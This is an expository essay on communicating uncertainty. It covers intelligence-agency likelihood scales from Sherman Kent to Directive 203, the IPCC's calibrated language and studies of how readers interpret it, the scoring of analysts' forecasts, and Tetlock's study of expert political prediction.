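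The poets' best argument was that there are probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, so a carefully chosen "probable" will be lost on someone reading for the general drift. Kent wrote that he saw the truth in this and deplored it. This is a strong argument against any scheme of defined words, since the definitions help only people who have learned them. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, printed alongside Kent's essay, found that even among professionals there was reasonable agreement about "probably" but none about "serious possibility". The argument is weaker against numbers, because readers can tell 65 per cent from 20 without a glossary, although they may take the 65 for a measurement.

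Kent never got his table printed in the estimates. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates, a few of whom he persuaded.

### From "a fair chance" to Directive 203

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They thought it had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but in their written report to President John F. Kennedy they said only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable. The landing failed within days. Gray came to believe that his wording had helped cause the blunder, and Kennedy resented not being warned more clearly. The figure of 30 per cent might not have stopped him,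 but he would have known that his military advisers expected the plan to fail.

The next famous failure involved wording that sounded too sure. In October 2002 the agencies issued an estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It introduced many claims with "we judge" or "we assess" but stated them flatly, for instance that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes. After the American invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Kent had listed "we believe" and "we estimate" as equivalents of "probable", and in 1964 he saw "we judge" coming into use in the same sense. On that reading, a claim introduced with "we judge" would be about 75 per cent likely, but few readers could have known that. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that when analysts define "we judge" as the mark of an estimate and then write as if they were certain, an attentive reader can't tell whether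 the statement is a fact or an assessment.

In 2004 Congress required the agencies to review whether analysts were properly expressing their uncertainty. Estimates published in 2007 therefore included a page with a chart of terms running from "remote" to "almost certainly". It gave no percentages, because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) compared one of these charts with one in a 1974 defence intelligence estimate on China, and found them so alike that a reader could use the old chart to interpret the new estimate.

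In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser responded to the worry about false rigour. They argued that a number records how strongly an analyst believes something, which may be a rough belief, and need not be a measurement of the world. An analyst's belief can be found by offering a choice between two ways to win the same prize. In one, the analyst wins if a foreign leader falls by the end of the year. In the other, the analyst wins if a red marble is drawn from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. An analyst who prefers the urn thinks the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 per cent. Changing the mix of marbles until the analyst has no preference reveals the probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser also pointed out that an analyst limited to seven terms is in effect limited to seven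 numbers, and that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

American intelligence agencies have since attached percentages to their words for likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them, set out the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
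| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive is still in force, and was listed in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* in April 2026 and by the Federation of American Scientists in July. ODNI has amended it twice, in December 2022 to change the office that hears analysts' complaints and later to require annual training, but neither amendment changed the scale. The directive also makes Kent's objection to evasion official policy. Analysts must not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, and must be as clear as possible about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event so that others can check their accuracy.

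Under this scale the Board of 1951 could not have agreed so easily. Kent would have needed "likely" for his 65 per cent, and his most doubtful colleague would have needed "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The scale's terms are still broad. "Likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent, which loses accuracy by an amount researchers have since measured, and there is no term for a one-in-a-thousand risk. Wintle and colleagues also found in 2019 that readers did not agree closely enough on what the terms meant for such messages to work as intended, a result that *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-examines.

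Analysts may not use the scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage followed it. The writer proposes replacing its seven steps with four, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that publishing a scale doesn't by itself change how analysts write.

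### Confidence and probability

Analysts also report "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, which is supposed to describe how good the evidence for an estimate is, separately from how likely the event is. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing on heads, and somebody might give the same chance to either side in a match between two teams they had never heard of, but the number for the coin rests on much better evidence.

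In practice, likelihood and confidence are hard to keep apart. In an invented example from a paper by the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and add that this judgement carries moderate confidence. It makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for the quality of the sources, but later dropped the experiment. After the first version of Directive 203 told analysts in 2007 to state their confidence, most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about what earned each one, and senior officials complained that they couldn't follow the result. Directive 203 now forbids analysts to put a confidence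 level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the university's paper, the confusion had continued, and analysts seemed to be choosing "moderate" by default.

The best-known example is the January 2017 report by US intelligence agencies on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It judged that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. The sentence began "we assess" and included no term from the likelihood scale, so the public learned that the agencies' confidence differed but not how likely any of them thought the claim was. The confidence levels can't be translated into probabilities such as 90 and 60 per cent, because the report's annex defined them by the quality of the sourcing. The National Security Agency could have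 thought the claim very likely while trusting the sources less.

Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed replacing the confidence level with a statement of how far the estimate might move. Suppose analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that a fugitive is in a certain house. They might add that within a month there is a 35 per cent chance of proving that he is there, a 15 per cent chance of proving that he is not, and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing. These figures have to average out to the present estimate:

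0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.50 × 70% = 70%.

Analysts can state how far their estimate might move as new information arrives. The possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood, should average out to the current one. If they didn't, the analysts would be expecting to change their minds in a known direction, and should do so now. An official can use this statement to decide whether to wait for more information, which "moderate confidence" doesn't help with.

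### The bin Laden estimates

One example comes from the hunt for Osama bin Laden. By the spring of 2011 the CIA had found a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send in special forces. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's account of a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 per cent, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60. Most of the others said about 80, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. Days after the raid he called it "a 55/45 situation", according to the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011).

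Friedman and Zeckhauser thought Obama had discarded information. If the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally credible, averaging them gives 69 per cent. The lowest came from a Red Team whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight, and leaving it out raises the average to 78 per cent. Friedman argued in a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014) that Obama's description of the odds as a coin flip gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

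Averaging works here only because the advisers were looking at the same evidence. Two analysts might both start by giving a war a 5 per cent chance. One learns that the country is importing weapons and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. Someone who knew both facts would probably go above 40, so the average of 35 would be too low. In 2011, by contrast, Morell said the advisers differed because of their past experience. He had worked on the Iraq estimate and distrusted partial evidence.

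Bin Laden was in the compound, so the team leader's 95 per cent scores 0.0025, the average of 69 per cent scores 0.10 and Obama's fifty-fifty scores 0.25, though this is again only one outcome. Obama told CBS that killing or capturing bin Laden was worth the risk at 55/45, so a higher number would have strengthened the case without changing his decision.

Obama had reason to be annoyed, because his advisers had left him to reconcile their figures himself. Some people take his complaint as evidence that probabilities confuse decision makers, but the numbers let him ask why one adviser said 95 percent and another 40. A single agreed phrase would have hidden that disagreement, as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

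### Scoring intelligence forecasts

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is about how to express beliefs, and leaves open whether intelligence analysts' beliefs are accurate. The best evidence on that question comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by the 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10. These numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so the officials who received the finished versions saw only the words.

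The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Of these, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which they thought too imprecise to translate into one. Another 381 had numbers, but the outside experts who checked the outcomes could not give a clear verdict, because the forecast was too loosely worded or the outcome was too mixed. So even in a unit that was trying to be specific, nearly a third of the forecasts could not be scored for these reasons. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 remained.

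These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, which splits into the three parts described earlier:

0.074 = 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty).

Somebody who always gave the overall frequency as their forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 per cent. Including the excluded forecasts made little difference. The average score was 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes coded the unclear outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, according to the balance of evidence, and 0.097 when they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent.

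The analysts' limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. The gap was wider for harder questions and for those that mattered most to policy, where a mistake would be most embarrassing. Mandel and Barnes interpreted this as professional caution in front of sceptical readers. They could remove most of the miscalibration by making the forecasts more extreme, so that 75 per cent became 90 and 90 per cent became 100. Changing 90 to 100 is risky outside their data, because the log score gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 100 per cent doesn't happen.

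The analysts chose what to forecast and may have chosen questions with fairly clear answers. Mandel and Barnes tested this in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which drew 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them by translating their words into numbers. They again found good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

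American forecasts have a more mixed record. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found early overconfidence that lessened over time. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts and found them poorly calibrated overall. Those reports gave no numbers, so the researchers had readers supply the probabilities they thought the wording implied. A bad score could therefore come from the analyst's judgement or from the wording.

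Friedman's own study is much larger. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, most of them studying at military colleges, made 63,130 judgements in online surveys. They were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement. The bias was similar whether they answered in numbers or in words, which counts against the idea that numbers create false certainty. Two minutes of training reduced the bias significantly.

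The Canadian and NATO studies measured different things, so their findings need not conflict. Friedman's officials gave quick personal answers, while a manager and often several colleagues had reviewed each Canadian forecast, and its author might have to defend it. Review may have turned overconfidence into excessive caution. If so, a general warning against overconfidence could do harm, as Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, because it would push analysts who are already too cautious into vaguer estimates. An agency has to score its analysts' forecasts to know which warning they need. According to Friedman, the American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to too much criticism.

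## The climate panel's likelihood scale and how people hear words and numbers

In 2015 the American intelligence agencies assigned percentages to their words for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments, had already used a similar scale for about ten years. Psychologists have tested the panel's terms on readers in 24 countries, so there is good evidence on whether people understand such words as they were defined.

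Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the version now in use.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so "likely" formally includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". They also differ from those used in intelligence. An event with an 85 per cent chance is "very likely" under Directive 203 but only "likely" in a climate report.

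The panel rates confidence separately, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). The 2005 guidance gave these levels numerical values, but Mastrandrea and colleagues removed them and told authors that confidence should not be read as a probability. Authors usually report a likelihood or a confidence level, but not both. A likelihood term on its own implies high or very high confidence, but readers need to know the guidance to recognize this.

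The panel wanted defined terms partly so that its three working groups would use the same language. In the 2007 reports, one group relied mostly on likelihood terms, another mixed likelihood with confidence, and the third used only descriptions of evidence and agreement. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, also note in favor of words generally that one word can cover a wide range of probabilities and so accommodate experts who disagree.

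Mastrandrea and colleagues told the panel's authors to prefer a range such as 90–95 per cent, or a full probability distribution, to a term from the table when they had enough information. If the processes are poorly understood, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they should add a confidence level where possible. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggested that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Doing this would have shown Kent's Board what its members meant by "serious possibility".

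The panel has kept this guidance for its seventh assessment cycle, which began in 2023. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two workshops in February 2026, cites the 2010 note as the basis for the panel's confidence statements. The panel has not endorsed the briefing, but Jim Skea chairs the panel. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues), a working paper from January 2026, proposes a way to apply the existing guidance to research on climate policy.

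*Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three of the panel's special reports, notes complaints that authors had applied the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. It also found that authors still used confidence terms heavily, after a significant increase in earlier reports. These terms make the reports harder to score because they don't give probabilities.

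The panel calls its terms "calibrated language", but this means only that they have agreed definitions. It is hard to check whether its "very likely" findings prove true at least nine times in ten. Some findings are about the past, so no future event will settle them, such as the panel's 2007 judgement that the second half of the twentieth century was very likely the warmest 50-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 500 years. Others have distant deadlines, such as the judgement that a "large abrupt transition" in the ocean's overturning circulation was very unlikely this century. Scoring that one in 2100 will also require definitions of "large" and "abrupt".

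### What readers take the terms to mean

Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the sentence could mean. One group saw only the sentences, while a second could also open the panel's table at any time. The next table shows the percentage of readers in each group whose lowest and highest values both fell within the panel's range.

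| Term | Panel's range | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, since somebody who thought "likely" meant 60 to 90 per cent would count as only partly consistent. Most answers were partly consistent, but for "very unlikely", about half of the readers in each group gave a range entirely above 10 per cent. Readers' best estimates also shifted towards the middle of the scale, especially for the most extreme terms. Access to the table helped only a little.

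The experimenters may have made "very unlikely" harder to understand than necessary. To balance the terms, they rewrote four of the sentences, so that one said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse. Negative wording can't explain the whole result, since readers also did badly on the "very likely" sentences, which were plainly worded.

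Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 British adults to turn five of the panel's terms into percentages. The median answers for the middle terms were close to what the panel means, at 25 per cent for "unlikely", 50 for "about as likely as not" and 70 for "likely". The medians for "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain" were 5 and 95 per cent, while the panel's limits are 1 and 99. A reader who takes "virtually certain" to mean 95 per cent therefore allows for five times as many failures as the panel's limit does. Individual answers varied widely, and some people put "virtually certain" as low as 20 per cent.

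### Printing the number beside the word

The remaining volunteers in the Illinois experiment saw a range of numbers next to each term, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers agreed better with the panel's ranges and moved less towards the middle, and the gap between their lowest and highest values was narrower. Budescu and colleagues had expected this format to work better than the separate table because it reminds readers of the definition every time the word appears.

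The team then repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages, collecting almost 11,000 responses, as Budescu, Por and colleagues report in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports. Half of them, chosen at random, were given the panel's table, and the other half saw the numbers in the sentences themselves. Budescu (2016) summarised the results for the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, readers thought the probabilities were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Readers who saw the numbers in the sentences came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

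The numbers also made readers' interpretations of the terms more alike across languages, which matters because the panel publishes in six. In *Lost in Translation?*, Harris found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the panel's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from one reader to another.

Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales and found that people understood them better than the official scales of the panel and of American and British intelligence bodies. For the climate terms, they worked out the best cut-off points from American answers and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40 per cent of these readers'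 estimates matched the new definitions, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's.

That is a real improvement among readers who had no part in setting the cut-offs, but most answers still missed. Readers' natural meaning of "very likely" starts well below 90 per cent, so a panel that adopted it would lose its short way of telling governments that a finding is at least 90 per cent probable. Budescu's other recommendation avoids this problem. He advised the panel always to print a range beside the term, and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

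### Phrases that nobody has defined

Most speakers use these words without a fixed scale. Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people how often an event happens if somebody calls it "likely", "a real possibility" and so on. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, reports the range that covered the middle 90 per cent of answers for each phrase. It was 55 to 90 per cent for "likely", 20 to 80 for "real possibility" and 90 to 100 even for "always". Kent had found the same spread of 20 to 80 among his colleagues in 1951. Women tended to give higher numbers than men.

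A speaker can exploit this spread by deciding what a word meant after the outcome is known. Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent. A forecaster who says 70 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A speaker who said "likely" can claim to have meant 90 per cent if the event happens and 55 per cent if it doesn't. The next table gives the scores for speakers who always claim the most flattering meaning.

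| What the speaker said | Event happens | Event does not | Average, if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "70 per cent" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| "Likely", as the panel defines it (66–100%) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| "Likely", undefined (55–90%) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "A real possibility" (20–80%) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A speaker who calls an event "a real possibility" appears to have forecast very well whether or not it happens. The panel's definition of "likely" leaves less room for this, but still a good deal, because it covers such a wide range of probabilities.

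Context also changes what a word means. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research in which "possible" stood for anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. Listeners took the word to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. One plausible reason is that people soften bad news and listeners correct for it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned the panel's authors that readers similarly adjust a term's meaning to the size of the consequences.

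### Why speakers prefer words

Speakers tend to prefer words for likelihood, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen described this mismatch, which psychologists call the preference paradox, in 1990. Speakers may prefer words because vagueness serves them, but they may also have innocent reasons. Budescu writes that people find words more natural and avoid exact numbers because these can suggest too much precision.

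The preference also varies. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis preferred numbers when precision mattered, and more so when the consequences were serious. That is in tension with the long resistance to numbers in American intelligence. The same review cites evidence that people are more likely to hedge, in the ordinary sense, when the consequences are serious or when they are talking to someone of higher status, and both conditions apply to someone advising a president.

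A more direct test of whether hedging is evasion is how a speaker's reputation fares after a wrong forecast. Drawing on earlier work by Marie Juanchich and by Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, Bodenberger and Thommes say speakers prefer words to numbers because a vague phrase helps them stay credible when a forecast fails. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and others that point in a similar direction. Confident speakers were more persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better.

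The finding about confident speakers compares sounding sure with admitting doubt, so it doesn't show that vagueness benefits forecasters. A forecaster who says "60 per cent" has also admitted doubt. If listeners forgive that forecaster as readily as one who says "probably", honest speakers lose nothing by using numbers. To show that vague words protect forecasters from blame, an experiment has to give listeners a word and a number that they take to mean the same chance, let the forecast fail, and compare how much credibility each forecaster loses.

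The answer may differ between high and low probabilities, because "unlikely" and "doubtful" draw attention to the event not happening, while "a 20 per cent chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will. If the event then happens, someone who said "unlikely" may look more wrong than someone who said "20 per cent", even though both meant the same thing. Words would then protect a speaker who had called an event likely, but make one who had called it unlikely look worse.

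Numbers also leave some room for evasion. Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners treat round figures as approximate, so a speaker who says "50 per cent" commits to less than one who says "52 per cent". A scorer can still use the 50 per cent figure, though.

### When people translate the word correctly

Words may have drawbacks besides misunderstanding. Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether people act differently on a word and a number that mean the same thing to them. In their online experiment, 200 British participants each drew lottery tickets from five urns. A winning ticket was worth 200 pence and a losing one nothing. The instructions gave the chance of winning as a number to 51 participants and as one of the panel's terms to the other 149.

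After each draw, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket without knowing whether it had won. The computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above the stated price, the participant sold the ticket for the amount offered, and otherwise kept it. The stated price affected whether the ticket sold but not how much the buyer paid, so participants did best by stating what the ticket was worth to them. The table gives their average prices in pence.

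| Chance of winning | Average payout | Price when told the number | Price when told the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| 25%, "unlikely" | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| 50%, "about as likely as not" | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| 75%, "likely" | 150 | 154 | 140 |
| 99%, "virtually certain" | 198 | 173 | 163 |

People who had read words set lower prices for the three better tickets. Some of them might have thought "likely" meant less than 75 per cent, so Bodenberger and Thommes compared the number group with only those participants who had translated the word roughly as intended, and adjusted for age and sex. The gap remained, at 14 pence for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence for "likely".

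Their explanation is that people dislike not knowing the odds. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people preferred betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture. Someone who reads "likely" and guesses that it means 75 per cent can't be sure the guess is right, so they pay less for the ticket.

The evidence is suggestive but not firm. Just 51 people saw numbers, and the differences in the raw comparison were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The 23-pence gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 44 pence, based on the published standard error. Words didn't always lead to worse decisions, since at 50 per cent the word group's price was closer to the ticket's average payout. The result may also not carry over to floods and heat waves, because the tickets offered only gains, and Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that people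 may dislike unknown odds only for gains with moderate or high chances.

### Direction and weak evidence

One good argument for using words is that they can steer people towards or away from acting. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that "possible" encourages people and "doubtful" makes them cautious, independently of the probability they attach to the words. A doctor who says recovery is "doubtful", rather than giving a 30 per cent chance, offers advice as well as an estimate.

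This effect lets a speaker steer a decision without giving a reason, which is a drawback. Mastrandrea and colleagues treated it as something to correct. They told the panel's authors that people react worse to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and suggested reporting both. Smithson found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse, which is another reason not to rely on the effect. It was not visible in the lottery either, where "unlikely" lowered prices by 9 pence compared with "25 per cent", a difference that could easily be chance, although earlier experiments had found that negative phrases made people less optimistic. An adviser who favours caution can give the probability and recommend caution separately.

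The other argument for vague words is that they suit weak evidence, because an exact number would claim too much. But the reader can't tell why a word is vague. An expert might write "a real possibility" because the data are poor, or because they would rather not commit despite having good data. The panel's guidance addresses this by requiring authors to describe the evidence separately and letting them widen the numerical range when they know less. A reader who sees "likely (60%–85%)" knows how unsure the authors are and can later judge them by that range.

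## Expert commentators: Tetlock's study and later attempts to grade public predictions

Newspaper columnists and television pundits almost never give probabilities with their predictions. To find out how accurate political experts were, Philip Tetlock had to ask them for numbers, on questions he wrote himself. He began in 1984 and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. All of them commented or advised on political and economic trends as part of their work, and they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. Tetlock asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields.

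### Three outcomes and ten points

Each question offered three possible outcomes. An expert might judge whether a government would lose strength at the next election, keep its position or improve it, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, so that 8, 1 and 1 meant probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Exactly one outcome had to come true, so Tetlock could score the answer without deciding what the expert had meant by a phrase.

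Tetlock's benchmark for pure chance was a chimpanzee throwing darts, which meant giving each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat this benchmark on average. Tschoegl and Armstrong write that when the choices were "better", "same" and "worse", the forecasters frequently did worse than an even split.

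An expert can know more than the chimpanzee and still get a worse score. If the Brier score is averaged over three possible outcomes, with lower scores being better, the chimpanzee's even split scores 0.22 whatever happens. An expert who gives the outcomes 80, 10 and 10 per cent scores 0.02 if the favourite comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the favourite has to come true about 57 per cent of the time for the expert to do better than the chimpanzee. An expert whose favourites came true half the time would be picking winners much better than chance, but would still score worse than the chimpanzee because 80 per cent was too confident.

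Tetlock's experts made this kind of mistake on a large scale. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* quotes his finding that the most optimistic experts gave an average of 65 per cent to good outcomes that happened 15 per cent of the time, while the most pessimistic gave 70 per cent to bad outcomes that happened 12 per cent of the time. The optimists' forecasts would have an average Brier score of about 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 per cent. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called serious overconfidence the book's major finding.

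Tetlock also compared the experts with other people and with mechanical rules. Specialists did about as well outside their field as within it. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than either group of specialists. Rules that extended the recent past did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did much better still.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was harder on the experts than it looked, because Tetlock asked difficult questions and offered only sensible answers. The chimpanzee could never guess, for example, that the economy would grow by a million per cent. Caplan argued that the experts would have beaten it if some of the questions and answers had been silly. That explains why the chimpanzee did so well, but not why the experts lost to the simple rules, which had the same three answers to choose from. Collins suggests that the experts, who were filling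 in a survey with nothing at stake, probably answered many questions without much thought. He adds that this doesn't explain why they did no better in their own fields, where they should have had the answers ready.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some of the 284 experts were consistently better than others. Experience, subject knowledge and being on the left or the right did not explain the difference, although moderates did better than extremists. The difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who was quoting the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs explain events with a favourite theory and are confident in it. Foxes draw on many sources, doubt grand theories and tolerate loose ends. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than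 hedgehogs, but they too did worse than the statistical models.

Hedgehogs more often gave probabilities of 0 or 100 per cent, and were wrong more often than right when they were boldest. They expected too much change. Their long-range forecasts in their own specialities were especially poor, perhaps because knowing more made it easier to defend the theory they had started with.

They also learned less from mistakes. Tetlock asked experts how sure they were of their own view of the world, and how likely an event was if that view was right and if a rival view was right. He could then work out how far the outcome ought to change their minds. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent sure of a theory that gives an event a 90 per cent chance, while the rival theory gives it 30 per cent. If the event fails to happen, the chance that the expert's theory is right should fall to

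(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36.

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who had been wrong moved 59 per cent of the distance they should have, and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If both began 80 per cent sure of a theory and should have dropped 44 percentage points, to 36 per cent, the fox would end up 54 per cent sure and the hedgehog 72 per cent. When the evidence favoured their own side, hedgehogs moved 80 per cent of the way and foxes 60.

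The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident, and Tetlock argued that the qualities that make a good forecaster make dull television. Tschoegl and Armstrong describe the ideal studio guest as a combative hedgehog facing another with the opposite view, and say a debate between foxes would "dissolve into a miasma of nuance". The correlation between media appearances and overconfidence doesn't show whether producers pick overconfident people or whether being on television makes people overconfident.

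Hedgehogs are more useful in groups than alone. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' extreme errors point in different directions and partly cancel. If one hedgehog gives an event a 90 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent, their Brier scores average 0.41 whether or not it happens, but the average of their forecasts, 50 per cent, scores 0.25.

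### "Almost right" and other defences

Tetlock went back to the experts whose forecasts had failed and collected their explanations. LeCompte lists seven kinds. The table applies them to an invented expert who, in 1992, gave a 90 per cent chance that Canada would break up within five years. In the real 1995 referendum, Quebec voters rejected independence by just over one percentage point.

| Defence | What the expert might say |
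|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "My forecast assumed a deep recession, and there wasn't one." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen what happened in the last week." |
| A close call | "One more percentage point and I'd have been right." |
| Wrong only on timing | "Quebec will leave. It's just taking longer." |
| Politics is unpredictable | "No one can forecast a referendum." |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to warn people than to reassure them." |
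| Bad luck | "Even a 90 per cent chance fails sometimes." |

Any of these could be true. A result that close is evidence that a break-up had been possible, and one in ten forecasts made at 90 per cent should fail. But experts applied the defences only to themselves. They often asked for credit because an event had nearly happened, and almost none of them said a rival should get the same credit. Tetlock had titled a 1998 article on the subject *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. Experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had actually given, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

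Experts can use the timing defence indefinitely, because a forecast that Quebec will eventually leave Canada can never be proved wrong. Letting an expert drop a missed deadline turns a probability forecast into a vague one.

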